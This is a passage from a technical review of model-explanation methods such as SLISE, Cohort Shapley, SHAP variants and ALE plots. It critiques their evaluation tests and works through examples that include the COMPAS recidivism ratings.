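The agreement with theory is weaker evidence than it appears. The 2019 paper had already explained what is evidently the same jet, with the same values for all five features that the two papers share. In that explanation, the concentration of energy had the largest coefficient, 0.18, and every other feature had 0.05 or less. In the 2023 explanation, its coefficient is only the fifth largest of seven. The two networks had different inputs, and SLISE's scaling and settings also differed, so the explanations don't contradict each other.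 But both were taken to agree with the theory, so that agreement doesn't show whether either one describes its network correctly. The jet's momentum is also unusually high, 6.6 normalised units above the typical value, so there may be few real jets near it to support any explanation.

### The comparison with LIME and SHAP

Björklund and colleagues compared SLISE with LIME and SHAP on five datasets: the cars, the film reviews, the digits, the jets as a table, and the jets as images. They ran every experiment 100 times and gave LIME and SHAP 10,000 artificial rows per explanation, more than usual. For tables and text, they tried LIME with and without its bins. For images, they tried LIME with two sizes of patch, and SHAP with replacement pixels either grey or taken from other images. They also included a single linear rule for the whole dataset in the comparison.

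They measured local accuracy as the average difference between the explanation's prediction and the model's at the explained case. This difference is zero by construction for both SLISE and SHAP, so the measure can't show which of them is better. LIME has no such constraint, and its average error on the car data was 0.227 with bins and 0.296 without, both worse than the global rule's 0.194.

Coverage is the share of all rows for which the explanation comes within 0.1 of the model's prediction. The measure called stability is the explanation's error at the case's nearest neighbour, so lower values are better. For SHAP and LIME, the table below shows the better variant's figure for each measure.

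| Dataset | Measure | SLISE | SHAP | LIME | Global rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | coverage | 0.347 | 0.166 | 0.336 | 0.344 |
| | neighbour error | 0.137 | 0.176 | 0.306 | 0.157 |
| Jets, table | coverage | 0.743 | 0.274 | 0.411 | 0.739 |
| | neighbour error | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0.094 | 0.070 |
| Film reviews | coverage | 0.325 | 0.205 | 0.205 | 0.282 |
| | neighbour error | 0.204 | 0.205 | 0.248 | 0.198 |
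| Digits | coverage | 0.700 | 0.320 | 0.160 | 0.379 |
| | neighbour error | 0.049 | 0.055 | 0.088 | 0.560 |
| Jets, images | coverage | 0.399 | 0.276 | 0.262 | 0.245 |
| | neighbour error | 0.143 | 0.159 | 0.197 | 0.306 |

SLISE has the best coverage on every dataset, but coverage is very close to what SLISE maximises. Its loss counts the rows that a rule fits to within $\varepsilon$, and coverage counts those it fits to within 0.1. LIME and SHAP aren't designed to predict other real rows. SHAP compares keeping a feature's current value with replacing it, so its values aren't meant to be used as a rule for a different car or jet. The global rule is a fairer comparison, and it covers almost exactly as many rows as SLISE on the cars and the jet table.

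The neighbour error is more useful, because SLISE doesn't optimise it or take distance into account. If SLISE often fitted distant rows instead of near ones, as in the example at $x=4$, this error would be high. SLISE has the lowest error on four datasets and a slightly higher error than the global rule on the film reviews. Its error is only slightly lower than SHAP's on the reviews and the digits, and the spread of the errors between cases is often about as large as their average.

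These results don't separate the effect of real data from that of the regression method. The closest test is a hybrid that Björklund and colleagues tried on the images, which uses LIME's artificial images and smaller patches but fits the rule with SLISE. On the digits, changing only the regression method raised coverage from 0.160 to 0.265. Ordinary SLISE, with real images and single pixels, reached 0.700. Most of the improvement therefore came from switching to real images and single pixels, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of those two changes.

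### Tests that create unrealistic inputs

Coverage and neighbour error measure how well an explanation predicts the model's output, but not whether it identifies the features the model uses. To test this, Björklund and colleagues used a relevance test, in which they altered the features each explanation ranked highest and measured how much the prediction changed. They changed features in tabular data by one standard deviation and swapped dark and light in images. A larger change in the prediction indicates a better explanation. SLISE did about as well as the other methods, and on the jet images it was the only one that consistently found the right pixels.

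They acknowledge that this test generates new data, which SLISE is meant to avoid. The problem is severe for the jet images, where changing a pixel adds or alters particles, so the test relies on the kind of prediction they consider more or less random. If such predictions are informative, the case against explainers that use them is weaker than they claim, and if not, SLISE's best result in this test has little value.

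Many tests of explanations share this problem. The common deletion test removes the top-ranked pixels from an image and records how far the prediction falls. Sarpong and Commey point out that the prediction may fall because the altered image is strange rather than because the missing pixels were important.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The tester uses an explainer to rank the pixels of every image in the dataset, removes the highest-ranked share, trains a new model on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. The new model has learned from images with missing pixels, so such images are no longer out-of-distribution for it. If its accuracy falls much further than it does after removing random pixels, the explainer found pixels that carry information. In an experiment with artificial data,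 accuracy didn't fall until the procedure had removed 75% of the features and started removing informative ones.

ROAR requires a lot of computation because it trains a new model for each explainer at each share of removed pixels, and the 2018 paper repeats each training five times. Comparing five explainers at nine shares would mean training 225 networks. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) used the test only on CIFAR10, a dataset of small images, because of the computation required.

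Retraining also changes what the test measures. *GANMEX* (2020) observes that ROAR evaluates a series of new models, so its result reflects how well an explainer finds the key features of the dataset rather than those of one particular model. When a model is retrained without a feature, correlated features can compensate for its absence. Accuracy may not fall until ROAR has removed every feature that carries the same information, so an explainer that correctly identified the only one the original model used would get no credit for it.

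ROAR also appears to favour blurry explanations. The 2021 paper gives this as a possible reason why two explainers with smooth maps scored slightly better than its own. Smoothing its own map raised the score to about the same level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, since revised for a 2026 workshop) reports a persistent bias of this kind in both ROAR and a related test called ROAD.

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) found further problems with two tests that don't retrain the model, deletion and insertion. Insertion reverses deletion by adding pixels back in order of importance. Altered images can produce the expected output by activating internal features of the network that played no part in the original prediction. Without constraints, one method in the paper achieved top insertion scores with fragmented patterns of pixels, and it kept most of its score after the features that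 had supported the original prediction were removed. An evaluator can detect this only by looking inside the network, which is impossible with a black-box model.

Some tests of whether similar inputs receive similar explanations look for those inputs in the training data, much as Björklund and colleagues did when they used the nearest neighbour. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) criticises this approach for assuming that the data are free of errors and bias and match what the model has learned. Its own test generates similar inputs with a neural network, so the evaluation again uses artificial inputs.

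A test can avoid both retraining and artificial inputs, but it then favours one type of explainer. Sarpong and Commey describe a measure called infidelity, which compares the change that an explanation $\phi$ predicts with the actual change when the case $x$ is altered by a random amount $I$:

$$E_I\Big[\big(I^\top\phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

If each $I$ is the difference between the case $x$ and an existing row, then $x-I$ is that row, and the test queries the model only on real data. The explanation with the lowest infidelity is then the least-squares rule through the case, which is what SLISE computes without penalties when its tolerance is large enough to include every row. If $I$ instead comes from sampling like LIME's, the explanation with the lowest infidelity is a rule fitted to artificial rows. The test therefore favours the explainer that uses the same inputs as the test, and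 there is no known correct explanation we could use to decide which inputs are right.

### Sparse data and explanations that fit equally well

SLISE needs many more rows than features, but the car dataset has only 32 cars and ten features. A linear rule with ten coefficients can generally pass exactly through the explained car and ten others, whatever the model predicts for them. That is 11 of the 32 cars, or 34%, almost the same as SLISE's coverage. The penalty makes it unlikely that SLISE's rules were such exact fits, but we can't rule that out from the coverage alone.

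Repeated runs also agreed less when the data were sparse. Björklund and colleagues explained each case twice and compared the two feature rankings, scoring identical rankings as 1. SLISE scored 0.999 on the jet table, 0.664 on the digits and 0.816 on the cars, where every version of LIME and SHAP scored above 0.93. They attribute SLISE's low scores to having too few rows for the number of features, which gives the loss many local optima.

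A prediction can have several good explanations even if the search is perfect. In the six-point example, two rules fitted four points each, and a slight change to one prediction could have changed which one ranked first. Different tolerances and penalties produce more explanations. The loss doesn't depend on what the model does away from the data, so it gives no basis for choosing between rules that fit the same rows equally well.

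Correlated features make this worse. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in every row and the model is $x_1+x_2$, the coefficients (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2) all fit perfectly and have the same LASSO penalty of 2. When the features are only nearly equal, tiny differences in scale or fit determine which one SLISE keeps. The ridge penalty is 2 for (1, 1) and 4 for the other two, so it divides the weight evenly. Björklund and colleagues add it for images, where neighbouring pixels are highly correlated. But it would also divide the weight evenly if the model were $2x_1$ and ignored $x_2$. Because the penalty determines how the explanation treats correlated features, the user can't tell from the explanation which of them the model uses.

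A later method, *SLISEMAP* (Björklund, Mäkelä and Puolamäki, 2022), shows how explanations vary over a whole dataset. It fits a local rule for every row at once and places the rows on a two-dimensional map, so that rows with similar rules lie close together. As with SLISE, rows can be neighbours without having similar feature values. The map shows how many different patterns the model follows and which rows belong to each. The software can also mark other places on the map where a row would fit about as well, which reveals alternative explanations that a single run of SLISE would not show.

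## Attributing a prediction by comparing similar real cases

Mase and colleagues developed Cohort Shapley, which selects rows by their similarity to the case being explained, whereas SLISE selects rows by how well a linear rule fits them. Like SHAP, Cohort Shapley divides credit with the Shapley formula, but it never changes a feature's value. To measure what Elsa's retirement contributes to her predicted income, SHAP puts "retired" into other people's rows, while Cohort Shapley compares the average prediction for everyone in the table with the average for the people who really are retired.

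### From cohorts to Shapley values

The case under explanation is the target. The method has four steps:

1. For each feature, the user states which values count as similar to the target's. For a yes-or-no feature, this normally means the same value.
2. For each set $S$ of features, the method collects the observed rows that are similar to the target on every feature in $S$, whatever their other features. This group is the cohort $C(S)$.
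3. It averages the model's predictions over each cohort.
4. It enters these averages into the Shapley formula as the value function.

$$v(S)=\frac{1}{|C(S)|}\sum_{i\in C(S)}f(x_i)$$

With no features known, the cohort is the whole table. Each further feature can only remove rows. The target always stays because it is similar to itself, so no cohort is empty. The shares add up to the average prediction for the rows similar to the target on all features, minus the average for the whole table. If the target is the only such row, the sum is its own prediction minus the table's average.

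When "similar" means "identical", $v(S)$ is the conditional expectation in SHAP's definition, calculated from the rows of the table. Cohort Shapley doesn't have to assume that the features are independent, because the rows in a cohort already reflect the correlations in the data.

### Three binary features

Mase and colleagues illustrate the method with three features that are each 0 or 1, which gives eight possible cases. The target is (0, 0, 0). One model is $x_1-2x_2$, which does not depend on $x_3$. The other is $x_1x_2(1-x_3)$, which is 1 for (1, 1, 0) and 0 for all other cases. The table gives the cohort averages when all eight cases are equally common.

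| Known features | Cases in the cohort | Average of $x_1-2x_2$ | Average of $x_1x_2(1-x_3)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | −1/2 | 1/8 |
| $x_1$ | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| $x_3$ | 4 | −1/2 | 1/4 |
| $x_1,x_2$ | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1,x_3$ | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| $x_2,x_3$ | 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| all three | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For the first model, the target's prediction of 0 is 1/2 above average. Three features can arrive in six orders. In two of them $x_1$ comes first, in two it comes last, and in the other two it follows $x_2$ alone or $x_3$ alone:

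$$\phi_1=\tfrac16\Big(2\big[-1+\tfrac12\big]+2\big[0-\tfrac12\big]+\big[0-\tfrac12\big]+\big[-1+\tfrac12\big]\Big)=-\tfrac12$$

Learning that $x_1$ is 0 lowers the average by 1/2 at every stage, so $x_1$ has a share of −1/2. The same calculation gives $x_2$ a share of +1 and $x_3$ a share of 0, and the three shares add up to 1/2. For the second model, the shares are −1/12, −1/12 and +1/24.

Now suppose that the case (1, 1, 0) is impossible. The second model predicts 0 for all seven remaining cases, so there is no variation to explain. Every cohort average is 0, and every feature gets a share of 0.

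An explainer that mixes values from different rows would give a different answer. If it takes the absent features from the case (1, 1, 1) and only $x_3$ is known, it queries the model at (1, 1, 0) and gets a prediction of 1, while all its other queries return 0. The shares are then −1/6, −1/6 and +1/3. If it uses all seven real cases as background in turn, only one of them leads to the impossible query, and the shares shrink to −1/42, −1/42 and +1/21. These shares would be a thousand times larger if the model returned 1,000 at the impossible point, while the Cohort Shapley values would still be 0. Using only real cases also protects an audit against manipulation. Mase and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues (2020), in which a model that treated real people unfairly appeared fair in LIME and SHAP explanations because of its predictions at artificial points.

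Removing the impossible case also changes the first model's shares, to −0.55, 0.95 and 0.03. The model ignores $x_3$, but $x_3$ now gets a little credit because the removal left it slightly correlated with the other two features. Researchers disagree about whether an unused feature should get credit.

### Who counts as similar

Continuous features need a looser rule than an exact match. Mase and colleagues suggest counting a value as similar if it is within a fixed distance of the target's value, within a percentage of it, or in the same range. The percentage rule is not symmetrical. With a limit of 10%, a value of 90 is similar to a target of 100, but 100 is not similar to a target of 90.

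The choice can change the explanation completely. Suppose the income model that uses only age and retirement predicts yearly incomes, in thousands, of 0 for Anna, 16 for Bruno, 56 for Carla, 64 for David, 26 for Elsa and 30 for Frank. The average is 32. The table shows the explanation of Elsa's prediction under three rules for age.

| Ages are similar within | Cohort on age | Share of age | Share of retirement | Sum |
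|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | Elsa | −4 | −2 | −6 |
| 10 years | Elsa, Frank | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| 25 years | David, Elsa, Frank | +4 | −8 | −4 |

Under the widest rule, the age cohort includes David, who is 47 and has the highest predicted income, so Elsa's age appears to raise her income instead of lowering it. In the last two rows, Frank is similar to Elsa on both features, so the method explains the average of their two predictions. The sum therefore doesn't equal Elsa's own difference from the average, which is −6.

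Mase and colleagues accept that defining similarity is a burden, but prefer a rule that people can see and debate to one hidden inside another black-box model. Someone who objects to an explanation can ask who was in the comparison group. They cite studies of related problems in which dividing a variable into three, five or about ten groups was enough. These numbers are a useful guide, but analysts still need to repeat the analysis with other rules.

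Their 2020 analysis of the Boston housing data shows how much cohort Shapley can differ from a method that mixes rows. They trained a model made of many decision trees and explained its prediction of 28.38 for one entry. A Shapley explanation that took the absent features from the average row ranked the crime rate first. It queried the model at a point far from any real entry, where the model predicted 14.17, and they believe this unreliable prediction made crime look so important. Cohort Shapley ranked crime among the least important features.

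The two explanations also differ because they explain different gaps. The model predicted 13.43 for the average row, so the first explanation covered a difference of about 15. Prices in the data average 22.53, so Cohort Shapley probably explained a gap nearer 6. It also attributed a large share of that gap to ZN, the proportion of land zoned for large lots, although the model hardly used ZN. Areas with more such land have fewer poor residents, and the model did use a measure of poverty.

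### Explaining predictions without access to the model

Anyone with a table of the model's predictions for observed rows can compute a Cohort Shapley explanation, even if the model is secret.

The method can also average the true outcomes $y_i$ or the residuals $y_i-\hat y_i$ instead of the predictions $\hat y_i$. Shapley values are additive, so a feature's share of the residual is its share of the outcome minus its share of the prediction. If a feature gets a large share of a residual, the model probably made poor use of that feature. Hama, Mase and Owen (2023) point out in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* that an explainer that invents rows can't use outcomes or residuals, because an invented row has no true outcome.

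*Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2021) used these properties to study COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Its code is secret, but in 2016 Angwin and colleagues published its ratings for defendants in Broward County, Florida. They argued that it was biased against Black defendants because it wrongly rated them as high-risk more often than white defendants. Other researchers replied that the two groups reoffended at different rates, so except in unusual cases no tool could equalise both these error rates and the reliability of a high-risk rating.

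Mase and colleagues analysed 5,278 Black and White defendants using five features: race, gender, age in three bands, number of prior arrests in five bands, and whether the charge was a felony. Two defendants were similar on a feature if they fell into the same category. COMPAS rates risk from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted a rating of 5 or more as a prediction of 1 and the rest as 0. The outcome was 1 if police arrested the person again within two years. COMPAS did not use race, but it used information missing from this dataset.

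The table gives the average shares for each group. A share of 0.01 is one percentage point.

| Feature | Prediction: Black | Prediction: White | Outcome: Black | Outcome: White | Residual: Black | Residual: White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.067 | −0.101 | 0.032 | −0.048 | −0.035 | 0.054 |
| Prior arrests | 0.016 | −0.024 | 0.012 | −0.018 | −0.004 | 0.007 |
| Age | 0.012 | −0.018 | 0.007 | −0.010 | −0.005 | 0.008 |
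| Felony charge | 0.003 | −0.004 | 0.002 | −0.003 | −0.001 | 0.001 |
| Gender | 0.000 | −0.001 | 0.001 | −0.002 | 0.001 | −0.001 |

Race raised the prediction for every Black defendant and lowered it for every White defendant. The prediction columns sum to 0.098 for Black defendants and −0.148 for White defendants. COMPAS therefore predicted reoffending about 25 percentage points more often for Black defendants, and 17 of those points are attributed to race.

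Part of this credit comes from the association of race with the other four features. In one order out of five, race is added first and receives the whole gap of 25 points. For its overall average to be 17, it must still receive about 15 points on average in the remaining orders, where at least one other feature is already known. Race therefore seems to carry information that the other recorded features lack. This could reflect inputs to COMPAS that are missing here, or differences within the broad bands for age and prior arrests, but we can't determine which from the shares.

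The residual is −1 when COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending and 1 when it wrongly predicted none. Race's share of it was negative for Black defendants, who reoffended less than predicted, and positive for White defendants, who reoffended more. (Both papers also give −0.035 and 0.054 as the groups' average residuals. This looks like a slip, because the five shares should sum to the group's average minus the overall average, and the columns sum to −0.044 and 0.069.)

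Gender accounted for the largest share of the residual, −0.083 on average for women. It had almost no effect on the predictions for women (−0.002) but a larger effect on their outcomes (−0.085). Women were arrested again less often than men, and the ratings barely reflected this difference.

To measure uncertainty, Mase and colleagues used the Bayesian bootstrap, recalculating the shares 1,000 times with a random weight for each defendant. No weight falls to zero, so every target keeps its cohorts. Race's share of the residual was significantly negative for Black defendants and significantly positive for White defendants, among both men and women. They plot the uncertainty intervals but don't give numerical values. The interval for the Black defendant with the most negative share of all was wider, and they acknowledge that it doesn't account for their choice of an extreme case.

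Here, all defendants with the same values for the five features have the same cohorts, so they receive the same explanation, whatever COMPAS predicted for each of them. The features form at most 120 combinations, with an average of 44 defendants in each. The method therefore explains groups of defendants with the same feature values, although Mase and colleagues present it as a way to measure fairness for individuals.

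The intervals also account only for chance variation in who is in the dataset. Mase and colleagues warn that a missing feature could change the size or even the sign of some effects. They draw no conclusion about whether COMPAS is fair, and think the data are probably inadequate for judging this.

### When there are many features

The method suits the COMPAS data, which have few features and many rows. With more features, the cohorts shrink quickly. If a table has 1,000 rows and each known feature leaves a tenth of the remaining ones, only about one row besides the target is left after three features. Later features remove almost nothing, so in each order the first three or four features get nearly all the credit. Most of the averages used to calculate the shares then rest on a few rows. Mase and colleagues concede that such averages can be poorly determined, but argue that they are still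 much better determined than predictions at extreme or impossible points.

The other problem is that the number of cohorts doubles with every added feature, as the number of groups does for SHAP. A program can sample feature orders instead of trying them all, but may need a great many samples.

Hama and colleagues therefore developed a faster approximation, IGCS (integrated gradient Cohort Shapley). It gives each row a weight instead of including or excluding it. Let $J_i$ be the features on which row $i$ is not similar to the target, and give each feature $j$ a number $z_j$ between 0 and 1. Then

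$$w_i(z)=\prod_{j\in J_i}(1-z_j),\qquad v(z)=\frac{\sum_i w_i(z)f(x_i)}{\sum_i w_i(z)},\qquad \psi_j=\int_0^1\frac{\partial v}{\partial z_j}(\alpha,\ldots,\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

IGCS raises every $z_j$ together from 0, where all rows count equally, to 1, where only rows similar to the target on all features count. It adds up how much of the change in the average comes from each $z_j$. These shares $\psi_j$ have the same total as the Cohort Shapley values, but the computation grows only in proportion to the number of rows times the number of features.

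Hama and colleagues prove that when there are many features, $v$ is close almost everywhere to a kind of function for which the two methods agree exactly. But in the region the proof covers, the other rows have almost no weight, so $v$ is nearly constant at the target's own prediction and contributes little to any share. The shares depend mostly on the small region the proof leaves out, so tests matter more than the theorem for judging how closely the methods agree.

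The first test used particle collisions with 16 features, few enough to compute exact Cohort Shapley values. Each method ranked the features, and the score measured how quickly the cohort average moved as the features became known in that order. Cohort Shapley scored 10.2, IGCS 9.7 and a random order −0.5. When the score instead measured the effect of changing feature values, Cohort Shapley scored 5.8, IGCS 6.1 and Kernel SHAP 18.5. As with the infidelity measure, each explainer did best on the test that used its definition of importance. The tests still show that IGCS ranks features almost as well as the method it approximates.

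The task in the second test was to predict how strongly a molecule prefers fat to water from 1,024 features, each recording whether certain fragments are present. IGCS scored 0.32 and took half a second per molecule. Estimating Cohort Shapley values by sampling scored 0.05 in the same time, and only 0.15 with half a million samples, which took 75 seconds. Nobody can compute the exact values for so many features, so the scores show only that IGCS produced a better ranking, not that its shares were accurate.

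Hama and colleagues also used the residuals to look for a fault in the model. For the molecule with the largest error, one feature had a share of 0.032 in the true value but 0.009 in the prediction. Only 26 of the 2,000 molecules had that feature, so the model may have had too few examples to learn its effect.

### What TreeSHAP averages

Of the eight methods that Mase and colleagues compare, TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues published in 2020, is the only other one that uses only observed data. It works only for models made of decision trees and needs access to the trees, but it is fast and doesn't require the user to define similarity.

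Path-dependent TreeSHAP uses the training rows already sorted into each tree's leaves. For a set of known features, it finds every leaf the target could reach with those values and averages the leaves' predictions, with weights based on the number of training rows. For a forest, it averages the results across trees.

The observed rows in this average don't always share the target's known values. Suppose a tree separates people under 30 from the rest, then splits only the older group by retirement. If we know only that Elsa is retired, she could still belong in the leaf for people under 30, because that branch doesn't split on retirement. The average therefore includes the leaf that holds Anna and Bruno, neither of whom is retired. In effect, it includes the tree's prediction for a retired child. Cohort Shapley would average over only Elsa and Frank.

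Mase and colleagues object that similarity in the trees depends partly on the outcomes the model was fitted to, and differs from one tree to the next. In a dispute about fairness, people would want to know who the comparison group was, which is hard to say for a forest of several hundred trees. TreeSHAP also can't give credit to a feature the model doesn't use, so it could not have measured the role of race in COMPAS even with access to the code.

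### Predicting Shapley values with a neural network

Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *ExplainerPFN*, also explain predictions without querying the model, but they use a neural network that has learned what Shapley values usually look like. They describe it as the first method to estimate Shapley values without access to the model or example explanations. Cohort Shapley had already done this for its own value function, and they don't compare the two methods.

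ExplainerPFN learned to predict SHAP values by training on hundreds of thousands of artificial tables. For each one, a program drew a random causal graph, generated a table from it, and trained a small neural network to predict one of the columns. It then computed that network's SHAP values, which ExplainerPFN learned to predict from the features and predictions alone. Given a new table with its predictions, ExplainerPFN estimates a SHAP value for every feature in every row, and a final correction makes the values add up properly.

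Fonseca and Stoyanovich acknowledge that the data can't determine the right answer, because of pairs of models like $x_1$ and $11x_1-10x_2$. ExplainerPFN therefore estimates an average over the kinds of model in its training data. Since its training examples came from SHAP, they probably included many predictions for unrealistic combinations. If so, ExplainerPFN doesn't query the user's model at such points but still estimates what those queries would have contributed.

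They tested it on 11 real datasets with fewer than 15 features each and compared its estimates with the SHAP values of a random forest. The correlation ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, with a median of 0.44. For a small neural network, it ranged from 0.06 to 0.88, with a median of 0.46.

For comparison, Fonseca and Stoyanovich gave another pretrained network, TabPFN, a few correct SHAP explanations from each dataset to learn from. With the forest, ExplainerPFN did better than TabPFN on ten datasets when TabPFN had two examples, and on four when it had ten. TabPFN's correlations with two examples lay between −0.12 and 0.19, which doesn't support their claim that two examples are enough for high accuracy.

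In a case study of public health insurance in Alabama that used four features, the correlation was 0.32. The estimates for education and income followed the SHAP values closely, but those for age were much too large. Fonseca and Stoyanovich report that the method often gets the direction of an effect right but its size wrong, and that it performs worse as the number of features grows. They recommend it for a first check when nobody can query the model. With a table this small, Cohort Shapley is also practical in that situation, and its averages can be traced to particular people.

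## Creating artificial inputs that resemble real ones

SLISE and Cohort Shapley have too little data when a table has few rows or many features. An explainer can also avoid unrealistic queries by creating inputs that resemble real ones. It can change an observed row slightly, resample features from an estimate of their conditional distribution, or use a generative model, which learns to produce new examples similar to the data.

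### Moving a feature a short way

A partial dependence plot sets a feature to the same value in every row, even when that value is far from the row's own. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) plots, which move each row's value only to the two ends of a narrow interval around it. A version of the paper written with Zhu appeared in 2020.

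The method divides the range of feature $j$ into $K$ intervals with edges $z_0,\ldots,z_K$, usually with about the same number of rows in each. It queries the model twice for each row, with the feature at the lower and then the upper edge of the row's interval, and takes the difference. It averages these differences within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right:

$$ALE_j(v)=\sum_{k=1}^{k(v)}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,x_{ij}\in(z_{k-1},z_k]}\big[f(z_k,x_{i,-j})-f(z_{k-1},x_{i,-j})\big]-c$$

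Here $k(v)$ is the interval that contains $v$, $n_k$ is the number of rows in interval $k$, and the constant $c$ makes the curve average zero over the data.

The six people in the income table fall into three age intervals, with two people in each. The predictions below are invented figures, in thousands a year, for the model that uses all three features.

| Ages | Person | Prediction at lower age | Prediction at upper age | Change | Average change |
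|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 19 | Anna | 0 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| | Bruno | 2 | 16 | 14 | |
| 19 to 47 | Carla | 18 | 66 | 48 | 44 |
| | David | 14 | 54 | 40 | |
| 47 to 74 | Elsa | 22 | 27 | 5 | 2 |
| | Frank | 31 | 30 | −1 | |

The running totals at ages 9, 19, 47 and 74 are 0, 11, 55 and 57. Subtracting their average over the six rows, 41, gives the finished curve's values of −41, −30, 14 and 16. Elsa and Frank have much lower predictions than David because they are retired, and a marginal plot would show this as a fall in income with age. The ALE curve doesn't fall, because the method compares each person only with the same person at another age.

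Taking differences removes what the other features contribute. If the model is $x_1+x_2^2$, the term $x_2^2$ is the same in both queries and cancels. ALE therefore recovers each curve of an additive model, apart from a constant, even if the features are correlated. For $x_1+x_2$ with a correlation of 0.9, both ALE slopes are 1, whereas the marginal plots had slopes of 1.9. For the product $x_1x_2$, the ALE curve is $0.9(v^2-1)$, which has the U shape that the partial dependence curve lacked. Apley thinks it makes little practical difference which of these two curves is better, because nobody should read single-feature curves in isolation when features interact strongly.

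He tested the method on 200 points close to the line $x_2=x_1$. A decision tree with 100 leaves, trained on the outcome $x_1+x_2^2$, predicted far too high in the empty corner where $x_1$ is small and $x_2$ is large. The partial dependence plot for $x_1$ was therefore much too high at its left end, while the ALE plot stayed close to the true line. He then added noise to the outcome and trained 50 neural networks on fresh data. The ALE curves were close to the truth every time, but many of the partial dependence curves were useless. ALE also needs only two queries per row, however many intervals there are, while a partial dependence plot with 50 points needs 50 per row.

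Two of the twelve queries in the table still describe impossible people, though none describes a retired child. Bruno at age 9 has thirteen years of schooling, and Carla at 19 has seventeen. Narrower intervals would prevent this, but they contain fewer rows, which makes the averages less reliable. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), a paper that uses ALE plots, divides each continuous feature into 20 intervals. With 1,000 rows, that would leave about 50 in each.

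Borgonovo and colleagues turned these differences into two importance scores. The first is half the average squared difference. They concluded that extrapolation still affects this score, but the width of the intervals seems a simpler explanation. For a linear model and $K$ equal intervals covering a range of 1, the score is $\beta_j^2/(2K^2)$, which shrinks towards zero as the intervals get narrower, even if every prediction is right. The second score avoids this problem by dividing each difference by the width of its interval.

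### Shuffling what the other features leave unexplained

For permutation importance, Borgonovo and colleagues recommend a restricted shuffle that changes only the part of a feature that the others don't predict:

1. Convert every feature to normal scores. A value's normal score is the point at the same percentile of a standard normal distribution, so the median becomes 0 and the 97.7th percentile becomes 2.
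2. Use a flexible regression to predict the feature's scores from those of the other features.
3. Shuffle the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted scores, across the rows.
4. Add each row's new residual to its prediction.
5. Convert the result back to the feature value at the same percentile.

For the firms whose revenue and costs have a correlation of 0.9, the regression predicts a revenue score of 1.8 when a firm's cost score is 2. If the shuffle gives that firm a residual of −0.5, its new revenue score is 1.3, so it receives the revenue at the 90th percentile. An ordinary shuffle could have given it the revenue of a very small firm.

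Fisher and colleagues had already proposed shuffling residuals in 2019, but without normal scores. Their version can produce values outside a feature's range. If a feature runs from 0 to 1 and the regression predicts 0.95, adding a residual of 0.1 gives 1.05. Working with percentiles prevents this.

The method guarantees that the altered rows have the same distribution as the original ones if the features follow a Gaussian copula, meaning that their normal scores are jointly normal. The guarantee holds because the residuals in a joint normal distribution are independent of the other features, so a residual from one row is equally plausible in any other.

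Real features often don't meet this condition. Years of schooling hardly vary among nine-year-olds but vary a lot among adults, so applying a highly educated adult's residual to a nine-year-old could produce far too many years of schooling. Yes-or-no features such as retirement also fit badly, because many rows share the same value and so don't have distinct percentiles.

The ten-feature simulation couldn't reveal such failures, because Hooker and Mentch generated its correlated features with a Gaussian copula. On the real housing data, the restricted shuffle and the knockoffs, which also used normal scores, gave very different figures for ZN. A corollary in Borgonovo and colleagues' paper implies that the two methods should agree if the copula assumption holds and the model predicts perfectly, so at least one of these conditions must have failed.

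### Filling in the absent features

Kernel SHAP draws the absent features from their marginal distribution. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, changed only this step and kept the rest of the algorithm. They tried several ways of drawing the absent features conditionally:

- **Gaussian.** Fit a joint normal distribution to the data. Standard formulas then give the distribution of the absent features for any known ones.
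- **Gaussian copula.** Do the same with normal scores and convert the results back.
- **Similar rows.** Take the absent values from training rows that resemble the case on the known features, giving more weight to closer rows.
- **Combined.** Use similar rows if at most three features are known, and one of the first two methods otherwise.

With similar rows, the value function is

$$v(S)\approx\frac{\sum_i w_i\,f(x_S,x_{i,\bar S})}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D_S(x,x_i)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

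where $D_S$ is a distance on the known features that allows for their scales and correlations. A very large $\sigma$ gives all rows the same weight, which is ordinary Kernel SHAP. A small $\sigma$ keeps only close matches, which may be few. This comes close to Cohort Shapley, which would average the model's predictions for the similar rows as they are. Aas and colleagues first paste the case's known values into them, so their queries are still artificial, but only slightly if the rows are very similar.

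In one experiment, researchers simulated ten skewed features, nine of which affected the outcome. They trained models made of decision trees and explained 1,000 predictions. Because they had chosen the features' distribution, they could compute the correct conditional Shapley values numerically and measure each method's average error.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 1.182 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.181 |
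| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| Similar rows | 0.307 |
| Similar rows combined with Gaussian | 0.199 |

The combined method's error was about a sixth of Kernel SHAP's. This comparison assumes that the conditional values are correct, which not everyone accepts.

Another of their experiments tested a case where the sampler's assumptions were wrong. The data had three features and formed two separate clusters. Within each cluster, $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.2, but the cluster with the higher $x_1$ had the lower $x_2$. A normal distribution fitted to both clusters together therefore has a negative correlation between them. In the setting where the clusters were farthest apart, cases with $x_1=12$ have an average $x_2$ of −4.6, but the fitted distribution gives −5.9. Explanations based on either Gaussian method were less accurate here than those based on similar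 rows, but more accurate than Kernel SHAP's.

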